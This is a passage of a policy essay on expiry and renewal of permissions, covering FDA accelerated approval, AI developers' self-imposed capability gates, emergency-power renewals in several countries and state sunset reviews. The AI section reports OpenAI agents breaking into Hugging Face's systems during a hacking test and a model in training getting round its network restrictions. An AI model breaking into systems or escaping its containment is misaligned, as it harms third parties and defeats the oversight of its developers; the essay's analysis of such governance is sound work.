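The evidence took eight years to arrive, and the FDA took four more to act on it. Delay benefited the manufacturer because the drug could be sold until the agency finished. If the approval had ended automatically when the trial failed, Covis would have had to persuade the FDA to restore it. A fixed expiry date would be riskier, because a useful drug could lose its approval if its trial recruited slowly. Tying expiry to a failed trial, or to a missed deadline that the FDA declined to extend, would avoid most of that problem.

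Makena was an extreme case, and the FDA seldom has to force a drug off the market. RAPS reports that the agency has largely relied on companies to withdraw their drugs voluntarily after failed trials. But confirmatory trials are often late, and companies have little reason to hurry while a drug is selling well.

Congress changed the accelerated approval procedure in December 2022, in section 3210 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. Under a faster withdrawal procedure, the company can meet with the commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing, and the public can comment. The FDA noted that the new procedure did not cover Makena, because the agency had published its withdrawal notice before the law passed.

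Starting the trial earlier probably helps most. Patients who can get a drug on prescription have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so early approval can slow the study meant to check it. The 2022 law should shorten both the wait for evidence and the dispute afterwards. But it does not make approval lapse automatically, so the FDA must still decide to take a failed drug off the market.

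### Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection, so they suggested that governments might license the release, and potentially the development, of the most capable AI models. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would put a legal gate before deployment, but for now American AI companies set up most of their gates themselves.

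These gates use capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

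Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, went further and, on paper, gated training as well as release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, for now meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

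- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

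Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is probably when outsiders would most want one. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of the new version that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in as the danger became clear, but found that they moved slowly. It thought a single company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards.

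The company mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious when the harm would happen anyway. In the worked example, it means subtracting from the expected harm the harm competitors would cause if the project stopped. But each developer in a close race can make the same subtraction, so all of them may go ahead with a technology they would have refused if they could have decided together.

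### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI believed afterwards that the safeguards it used on released products would have prevented the break-in. The company had put its strongest protections at the release gate, and the break-in happened before any model reached that gate.

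On 7 August OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

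The evidence came from tests of a model that already existed. Training gates based on capability generally have this problem, because the developer must either predict a model's abilities or discover them once training has produced them. Astra went from "High at most" to "possibly Critical" within a few days of evaluations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

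The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and in the same statement judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company began the release two days later, less than a month after the whole process started, and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI went ahead because it wanted defenders to find and repair security flaws before attackers could use them, and because its tests suggested that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In simulated tests with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into the decoys 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted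 the tests itself. Astra also failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, leaving other safeguards to catch those attempts.

In the next decision, on 28 September, OpenAI instead halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It was still withholding the model in mid-November. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer refusing to release a model after paying to build it. The refusal was probably easier because OpenAI already had Astra to sell, so it gave up an improvement rather than its whole product.

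OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more regular system, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The table compares the two companies' gates, using version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Delay promised only in the two situations above |
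| Internal use | Safety review before a model leaves research | Internal approval based on a risk assessment |
| Release | Safeguards required at High or Critical, plus a safety review | Internal approval based on a risk assessment |
| Who decides | The company, with possible review by its safety advisory group and oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |

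Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. For an important model used only inside the company, Anthropic promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model was covered. The analysis can appear after employees have started using the model, so it informs the public but does not delay that use.

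### Can a company hold its own gate?

The obvious objection is that a company can rewrite its own rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments in February, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

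Anthropic has also loosened its safety policy in smaller ways. In 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard, it narrowed the group of insiders the standard had to guard against. Anthropic considered the second change minor and argued that the longer interval would produce better tests, which may be true. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad rule or avoiding an inconvenient one. OpenAI's changes since July have mostly made its rules stricter, but it could undo them by revising the rules again.

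Government gatekeepers rewrite their rules too, as the NRC did at Shoreham, but changing them is harder. An American agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the trust, and the company has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect. The company issued four versions of the policy between February and May 2026.

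Even so, developers have closed their own gates since the summer. Besides shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said that no particular danger had prompted them. Version 3.0 doesn't seem to have required them.

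These decisions suggest that *r*, the chance of a refusal when one is needed, is above zero at both companies, but they don't show that it is high. The companies acted after public break-ins, when further carelessness would have been very damaging to them, and most of the delays lasted only days or weeks. Outsiders can't tell how many other models the companies should have delayed but didn't.

Amodei (2026) doesn't want to rely on voluntary gates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. The assessments would cover models that companies use internally as well as those they sell. Otherwise, a legal gate would apply only at release and would have done nothing to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

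## Mandatory renewal votes: lessons from emergency powers

Emergency powers may let a government detain people without charge, ban meetings or put troops on the streets, and it can use them on the legislators, judges and voters who decide whether it keeps them. A company whose licence is about to expire can lobby its regulator or take it to court, but it can't arrest anyone. Emergency law is therefore the closest precedent for renewing permission for a transformative technology, whose holders might also gain power over their overseers.

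In a crisis, a consul of the Roman Republic named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, who outranked every other official for no more than six months. Most dictators resigned as soon as they had finished their task. The limit held for about three centuries. Then Sulla captured Rome with his army and became dictator in 82 BC with no end date, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. People still knew about the limit, but nobody who might have enforced it could resist the two men's armies.

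### Yearly renewal under the National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a special committee of the U.S. Senate found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts in an article for the History channel. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Some 470 provisions of federal law gave presidents extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set a procedure for new ones:

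1. The president declares an emergency, publishes the declaration and names the laws whose special powers he intends to use. Congress doesn't have to approve.
2. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days beforehand, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. He may do this every year without limit.
3. At least every six months, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, in the official wording on govinfo, the government's site for legal texts.
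4. If a member introduces a resolution to end it, a committee has 15 days to report. The full chamber then has three days for debate, and if the two chambers pass different versions, their negotiators have six days to file a report, as LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains.

The requirement to renew a national emergency each year is a sunset clause, but the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress has only a review clause, because the emergency continues even if neither chamber meets to review it. Surveillance powers that Congress renews by statute, however, lapse unless legislators act.

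The six-monthly duty has had little effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both chambers appear to read the duty as allowing a vote every six months if a member introduces a resolution, not as requiring one. Neither chamber voted on such a resolution until 2019. In March 2025 the House stopped the 15-day committee deadline from running out for the emergencies behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days under the Act.

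### What *Chadha* did to the power to say no

Congress originally gave itself an easier way to end an emergency. Under the 1976 text, it could pass a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court case about immigration, removed Congress's option to end a national emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives overruled the suspension by passing a resolution, as the law then allowed. The Court held that the House was in effect legislating, so its decision needed the Senate's agreement and had to go to the president for signature or veto. The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions, and in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act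 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

If every member votes, opponents of an emergency used to need 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators to end it. They now need 290 and 67 if the president vetoes the attempt, so he can keep an emergency going with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. The permanent permission in the earlier example with two chambers and a president was protected in the same way, except that here the president nearly always favours continuing, because he is using the power.

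The first test came in February 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress had refused him the money he wanted for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two thirds required. Congress passed a second resolution in September, and he vetoed that too. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second veto, seven votes short.

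Before *Chadha*, the first pair of votes would have ended the emergency within a month of its declaration. Instead, Congress could not end it, and it continued until voters had replaced Trump at the next presidential election and Joe Biden terminated it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump reinstated it when he returned to office in 2025.

Congress has ended only one emergency, the one for Covid-19, which it terminated by joint resolution in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already announced that he would let the emergency end in May.

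### Forty-seven emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the Act by 24 June 2026. It shows at least 47 clearly in force on that date. Six more, declared in 2024 and 2025, have no renewal notice of their own, which may explain why counts differ. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, for example, gives 48. More than half of the 47 were over 11 years old, and 12 had lasted at least 20 years.

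The United States is in crisis less often than these numbers suggest, because most of the emergencies exist to support economic sanctions. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president block foreign property only after declaring an emergency, so presidents tend to declare a new one for each country or group they want to sanction. Few members of Congress have had reason to fear these powers, and many support the sanctions. The record is therefore better evidence of inertia than of presidents intimidating the people who might stop them.

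The oldest national emergency still in effect is the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Trump continued it for another year on 3 November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies this in one sentence, saying that relations had not yet returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out their January 1981 agreements. *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post based on the Congressional Record, notes that this renewal and three others appeared in the Record for a day when the House sat for two minutes.

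Some emergencies do lapse. The Brennan Center found no sign that any president ever continued or terminated the emergencies for swine flu (2009), the electricity grid (2020) and critical minerals (2020), so they presumably ended after a year. An expiry date can end powers that a president no longer wants, which the law did not do before 1976. But even an accidental lapse may change little. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice, which Trump issued in March, came late. Presidents have renewed it ever since.

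Julie Myers Wood, a senior Treasury official in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has described how one of these powers, an order that lets the government freeze suspected terrorists' assets, became permanent. Nobody decided it should last, she wrote, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable" and reopening it was problematic (quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Her account fits what Collingridge called entrenchment.

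### The tariff ruling and its limits

Courts can also restrain a president, but they usually rule on what he may do under an emergency rather than whether it should continue. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the 1977 sanctions law does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). The decision upheld a ruling against two sets of tariffs, including one on imports from Canada, Mexico and China (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

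The emergencies themselves remained in effect, and on 24 March Trump continued the one over trade deficits for another year, which kept the law's other powers available. Mayer Brown's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that the White House also turned to other tariff laws, including section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 tariffs end after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so these were due to expire in July. The president needs votes to continue them, as he would under a true renewal requirement.

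The ruling matters for a more alarming use of emergency powers. In August 2026 the broadcaster Wayne Allyn Root urged Trump to declare an emergency over elections and impose new voting rules before the midterms. Root told him that, because of *Chadha*, only two thirds of both chambers of Congress could challenge such a declaration. Trump replied that "stranger things have happened", according to The Blaze's *Trump has media and left panicking over election national emergency threat* (2026).

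Root was right about the votes Congress would need to overcome a veto, but *Chadha* doesn't stop courts from ruling on a president's emergency actions, as they had just done in the tariff case. Herman (2026) argued in *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* that the Constitution gives presidents no basis for taking control of elections. Still, the proposal was to use an emergency power on the voters who would choose the next Congress, and they might have voted before a court ruled.

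The obvious reform is to make emergencies end unless Congress approves them. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that presidents have too often treated powers meant for unexpected crises as open-ended authority. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Under an approval rule, the 2019 border emergency would have ended when its first term ran out, because majorities in both chambers opposed it and the president can't veto a refusal to act. Without such a rule, the Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 can vote against an emergency every six months, but they will need many Republican votes to end one that Trump wants to keep.

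### South Africa's 60 percent rule and the law beside it

South Africa's 1996 constitution includes an approval rule for states of emergency. During the 1980s the apartheid government had ruled under states of emergency that it renewed year after year, and the constitution's drafters wanted to make such renewals much harder.

Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency can be declared only under an act of Parliament, and only when a threat such as war, insurrection or natural disaster endangers the life of the nation. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 of 400), and every later one needs 60 percent (240). Because these thresholds are shares of all members, not just those present, an abstention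 has the same effect as a vote against. Any competent court may decide whether a declaration or extension is valid.

A government with a bare majority can therefore keep an emergency going for less than four months before it needs votes from some of its opponents.

When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, South Africa's government used the Disaster Management Act of 2002 instead of declaring a state of emergency. The Act lets a minister declare a national state of disaster for three months and then extend it by one month at a time, without a vote in Parliament. Under it, the government confined people to their homes, closed most businesses and for a time banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco. The state of disaster lasted from 15 March 2020 until the start of April 2022, and the minister extended it more than 20 times.

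If the government had used section 37 for the same period, it would have needed eight extensions, seven of them requiring 240 votes. The governing African National Congress held 230 seats, so it would have needed ten more votes by early July 2020 and again every three months. Opposition parties might well have supplied them in the first year of the pandemic, but they could have bargained over the tobacco ban or the curfew first.

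The government had a respectable reason for its choice. A state of emergency allows Parliament to suspend some constitutional rights, while the disaster law leaves the whole bill of rights in force, and courts struck down or questioned some of the restrictions on that basis. The High Court in Pretoria rejected a claim by the Freedom Front Plus party that the government should have used section 37. Giving the milder power a weaker renewal rule is defensible in principle, but a government that can close most of the economy under a law that a minister can renew each month has little reason to seek the votes of 60 percent of the assembly. A strict renewal rule for a technology could fail in the same way if the developer could get similar permission under another law.

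### Ackerman's rising majorities

South Africa's threshold rises once and then stays at 60 percent. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a threshold that keeps rising. He wrote after the attacks of 2001 and expected each new attack to bring demands for further powers that ordinary politics could not withdraw.

In Ackerman's scheme, the president may act alone for a week or two. The powers then lapse unless a majority in both chambers approves them for two months. A further two months requires a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later term 80 percent. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with the most reason to look for abuses could see the evidence.

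Suppose 65 percent of an assembly supports a state of emergency and nobody changes their mind. The assembly renews it indefinitely under both simple majority rule and South Africa's rule. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency passes the first two votes but fails the third, so the powers end after about four and a half months. Whoever holds the powers knows this from the start and has a reason to finish the work in that time or to pass permanent laws that don't need emergency powers.

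The example changes if the holder can use the powers to gain support through success, favours or intimidation. The table shows what happens when support rises by the same number of percentage points before each new vote.

| Vote | Needed | Steady at 65% | Rising by 4 points | Rising by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Over 50% | Passes | 65%, passes | 65%, passes |
| Second | 60% | Passes | 69%, passes | 70%, passes |
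| Third | 70% | Fails | 73%, passes | 75%, passes |
| Fourth | 80% | | 77%, fails | 80%, passes |

A holder of emergency powers who starts with *s* percent support must gain (80 − *s*)/3 percentage points per term to pass the fourth vote. Starting from 65 percent, that is 5 points every two months. The scheme therefore stops holders only if their support grows too slowly, and the threshold stops rising after the fourth vote. A legislature could use the same scale for technology licences, with the same limitation.

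High thresholds also have a drawback. At 80 percent, just over a fifth of either chamber can end powers that the country still needs, or demand something unrelated in exchange for its votes. Ackerman accepts this because he thinks a legislature facing repeated, devastating attacks would reach 80 percent, and a country whose legislature could not reach it probably doesn't need the powers. That seems right for detention without trial, but less obviously so for slower emergencies such as epidemics, where people can honestly disagree about whether the danger has passed.

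A government could also get around the scheme by amending it. Ackerman proposed that Congress adopt the scheme by statute, which an ordinary majority can amend with the president's signature. A government with 65 percent support could therefore lower the 70 percent requirement before the third vote. Putting the thresholds in a constitution, as South Africa did, makes this harder unless the government also has the votes to change the constitution.

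### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador has tried something similar. Its constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days, and the Legislative Assembly must pass a new decree for each extension. Three quarters of the members must agree to suspend the main protections for people under arrest. The terms are shorter than Ackerman's, and even the first vote requires a larger majority than South Africa requires at any stage.

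On 26 March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 62 people. Early the next morning, at President Nayib Bukele's request, the assembly approved a state of exception, with 67 of its 84 members in favour. Police could now arrest people without telling them why or letting them see a lawyer at once, and could hold them for 15 days instead of three before bringing them to court. By the end of 2025 the assembly had renewed the decree more than 40 times and had never refused. At one renewal every 30 days, the total would reach about 57 by the start of December 2026.

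Meanwhile, and in the year before, Bukele's party changed most of the institutions that might have stopped him.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The new assembly dismisses the five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and replaces them |
| September 2021 | The new judges allow a president to seek a second consecutive term |
| March 2022 | The assembly approves the state of exception |
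| June 2023 | The assembly cuts its own size from 84 seats to 60 and adopts a seat formula that favours large parties |
| February 2024 | Bukele wins re-election with about 85 percent of the vote |
| January 2025 | The assembly lets a single legislature amend the constitution without waiting for the next one |
| July 2025 | The assembly abolishes presidential term limits and extends the term from five years to six |

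The new electoral rules had a large effect. In 2021 Bukele's party won about 66 percent of the legislative vote and 67 percent of the seats. In 2024 it won about 71 percent of the vote and 90 percent of the seats. With its allies, it controlled 57 of the 60 seats.

Ackerman's scale would have made little difference. The original 67 votes were 79.8 percent of the assembly, one vote short of the 80 percent the scale would have required for the fourth term. Bukele would presumably have sought that vote. Without it, the powers would have lapsed for a time, but the assembly elected in 2024 could have restored them with 95 percent of its votes.

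The ruling party already had a two-thirds majority and had replaced the constitutional judges ten months before the first decree, so the emergency does not fully explain the party's control over the bodies meant to oversee it. The renewals may also reflect what Salvadorans want. By the government's count, the murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024, and polls have consistently shown strong support for Bukele. Under the consent argument, a large election majority is about as good a reason for renewal as a government can offer.

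But the election took place while the government could arrest people without the usual protections. It had arrested more than 80,000 people by 2025, in a country of about six million, and human rights groups have documented many arrests of people with no link to gangs. Voters who opposed renewal risked more by saying so than they would have in 2021.

The renewals also fail as a way to learn whether the powers are still needed. The constitution allows an extension only if the circumstances that led to the suspension continue. The government first justified the powers by pointing to the high murder rate, but it now cites the low rate as proof that they work and warns that the gangs would return without them. Legislators have never said what murder rate would justify letting the decree lapse.

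### The army that Parliament renewed every year

England faced the same problem with a more dangerous power, the army. In December 1648 soldiers under Colonel Thomas Pride kept the army's opponents out of the House of Commons, and in April 1653 Oliver Cromwell used troops to expel the remaining members. A generation later James II built up a large standing army in peacetime, until William of Orange invaded and took the throne. Parliament needed soldiers, but its members knew that an army could govern without them.

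The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act the same year, after a regiment mutinied at Ipswich. The act let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion with death, and it expired after about seven months. Parliament generally renewed it for a year at a time. If it lapsed in peacetime, officers had to take a deserter before an ordinary court, which would treat him like any other employee who had left his job. The Crown also needed Parliament to vote the army's pay every year.

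Parliament used this power soon afterwards. When the war with France ended in 1697, William III wanted to keep a large army in case fighting resumed, but Parliament disagreed. It let the Mutiny Act lapse in 1698 and did not pass another for more than three years. In 1699 it limited the army in England to 7,000 native-born men, which forced the king to send his Dutch guards home. William was so angry that he drafted a speech of abdication, but he complied. The cuts may have been unwise, since war broke out again in 1702 and the army had to expand in a hurry.

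The Salvadoran assembly has not refused the president a renewal, whereas Parliament did refuse the king, even though El Salvador's formal rules should make renewals much harder to win. Its renewals come every month instead of every year and need three quarters of the assembly instead of a simple majority.

The main difference is who the legislators were and how they kept their seats. William did not lead a party that controlled the Commons. He could give members paid offices in return for their support, but he could not rewrite the electoral rules alone, and after 1694 he had to accept an election at least every three years. Bukele's party controlled the assembly, which could change the electoral rules, replace judges and eventually change the constitution. A high threshold protects against a holder who lacks the votes, but it does little against one whose allies have them and can set the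 rules under which their successors compete.

A lapse would also have weakened an English king more than it would weaken Bukele. A king who tried to keep his army without Parliament's consent would have had to find the money elsewhere and command men he could not lawfully punish for deserting, so the army would have grown weaker every month after the Act expired. The Salvadoran assembly also votes on the budget and could in theory cut off funding. But if only the decree lapsed, Bukele would still have a well-funded police force and army, and judges chosen by his party would decide whether they were acting within the law.

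Timing also helped Parliament, which refused renewal when the war was over and a smaller army seemed safe, much as Taiwan closed its reactors once they supplied little of its electricity. In wartime it nearly always renewed. The army grew over the eighteenth century and the vote became routine, but Parliament held it every year until 1955, when it moved to a new act about every five years. This long run of renewals somewhat resembles the American list of emergencies, except that the Crown had to obtain each renewal from people it did not fully control, while an American president can sign the notice himself.

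## How often an expiry date ends anything

The NRC has renewed 100 reactor licences without refusing one, and American presidents have continued most of their emergencies year after year. These cases could be unusual, since reactor owners and presidents have strong reasons to keep what they hold. But American states have also put end dates on hundreds of ordinary agencies and boards. About 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989 ended, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law*.

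### Fifty years of state sunset reviews

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. McMurtry (2008), in *A Federal Sunset Commission*, a report for Congress, counts 36 states with some version of sunset review by 1982. By 1990, 12 of the 36 had stopped using it. They complained of the time and money the reviews took, heavy lobbying by groups with a stake in the agencies, and fewer terminations than they had hoped. South Carolina dropped its sunset reviews in 1998 after finding that they cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

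Later counts disagree about how many states kept the process. In a 2001 survey that 45 states answered, 32 had adopted it at some point and half of those had since dropped it. McMurtry finds 24 states with active reviews at the end of 2006. States are hard to classify because some review agencies only when the legislature chooses to, and Rhode Island had a sunset programme that it didn't use.

The best figures on outcomes after 1989 come from Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*. They collected 505 reviews from 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014, and found that 104, or 21 percent, ended in elimination. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the rate was about 11 percent, and four states eliminated nothing. The sample wasn't random, and it covers one year in some states and up to eight in others,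 but the result is close to the earlier national figure.

Texas has one of the most active programmes. An agency there is abolished on its sunset date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. An abolished agency has up to a year to wind down.

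The Sunset Advisory Commission has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. Its *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright (7 percent) and 54 more abolished with their work transferred or consolidated, which brings the total to 16 percent. The categories are somewhat loose. In 2008 the commission reported 54 agencies abolished and 12 consolidated, so it seems to have reclassified some of the early cases.

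The Texas Lottery Commission shows why the transfers need separate treatment. A review found that the commission had been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature let the commission end by declining to pass its sunset bill, but moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, so Texans could still buy tickets.

These rates are also weak evidence of how often permissions end. Many of the boards license an occupation, which makes them safeguards in the earlier sense. When Texas abolished its licence for guard dog trainers, the trainers could keep working, with fewer rules. So a state may have ended 13 percent of its boards without ever stopping an industry that wanted to continue.

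### Why a low rate of endings proves little

A good permission should be renewed, so a long run of renewals is not in itself evidence of failure. Let *p* be the share of agencies that ought to end, *r* the chance that legislators end one of those, and *s* the chance that they end a good one by mistake. The share that ends is then

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Very different legislatures can produce the national figure of 13 percent. The first three columns below are invented.

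| Share that ought to end (*p*) | Bad agencies ended (*r*) | Good agencies ended (*s*) | Share of all agencies that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Legislators in the top row make no mistakes, while those in the bottom row choose no better than chance. The rate does set a ceiling on *r*, which can't be higher than the share that ends divided by *p*. If half of all the agencies deserved to end, legislators ended at most 26 percent of that half. To learn more, a researcher would need a separate judgement of which agencies were worth keeping.

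Counting endings also misses the agencies that survive in a different form. In an unscientific sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found that legislators renewed five agencies or laws with no significant change and seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two, and postponed one decision. In Texas, the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

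The threat of abolition helps explain this. Killing a bill is much easier than passing one, so an agency and its allied lobbyists can normally block reforms. When the agency's end date approaches, they need a bill to pass. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law* describes critics using this to raise subjects that committees would usually have kept from debate. The public benefit is less certain. The Texas commission claims to save $17 for every dollar it costs, but a 2009 dissertation that Baugus and Bose discuss found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

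### Temporary laws in Israel

Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, studied temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. They made up 3.49 percent of the legislation passed by the first Knesset (elected in 1949) and 15.41 percent of that passed by the nineteenth (elected in 2013).

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, reports that most of the temporary laws in the study had expired. Its author takes this as evidence against the common assumption that such laws rarely expire, and suggests that they may be a useful way to end policies.

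His other main finding, that the Knesset's use of temporary laws did not support the link scholars often draw between such laws, experimentation and better regulation, is less encouraging for the learning argument. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) therefore distinguishes the use of temporary laws as a regulatory tool from their political uses.

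An expired law may also have served its purpose. If a parliament passes a one-year tax measure and lets it end on schedule, nobody has been refused an extension, and the measure's supporters may be content. The Israeli result therefore shows that expiry dates often take effect, but it is weaker evidence that they end laws whose supporters want to keep them.

### Funding programmes after their date has passed

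The United States Congress often lets the authorization for a programme's funding expire and funds the programme anyway. In budget law, "authorization" has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this discussion. An authorization of appropriations is guidance to the committees that write spending bills on how much money lawmakers intend for a programme. When it expires, the law that created the programme can remain in force, and Congress can still fund the programme.

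The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (August 2026) found 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion of spending for that year. The comparable figures for 2022 were 1,118 expired authorizations and $461 billion, and about 44 percent of the authorizations had expired more than ten years earlier, according to ExecutiveGov.

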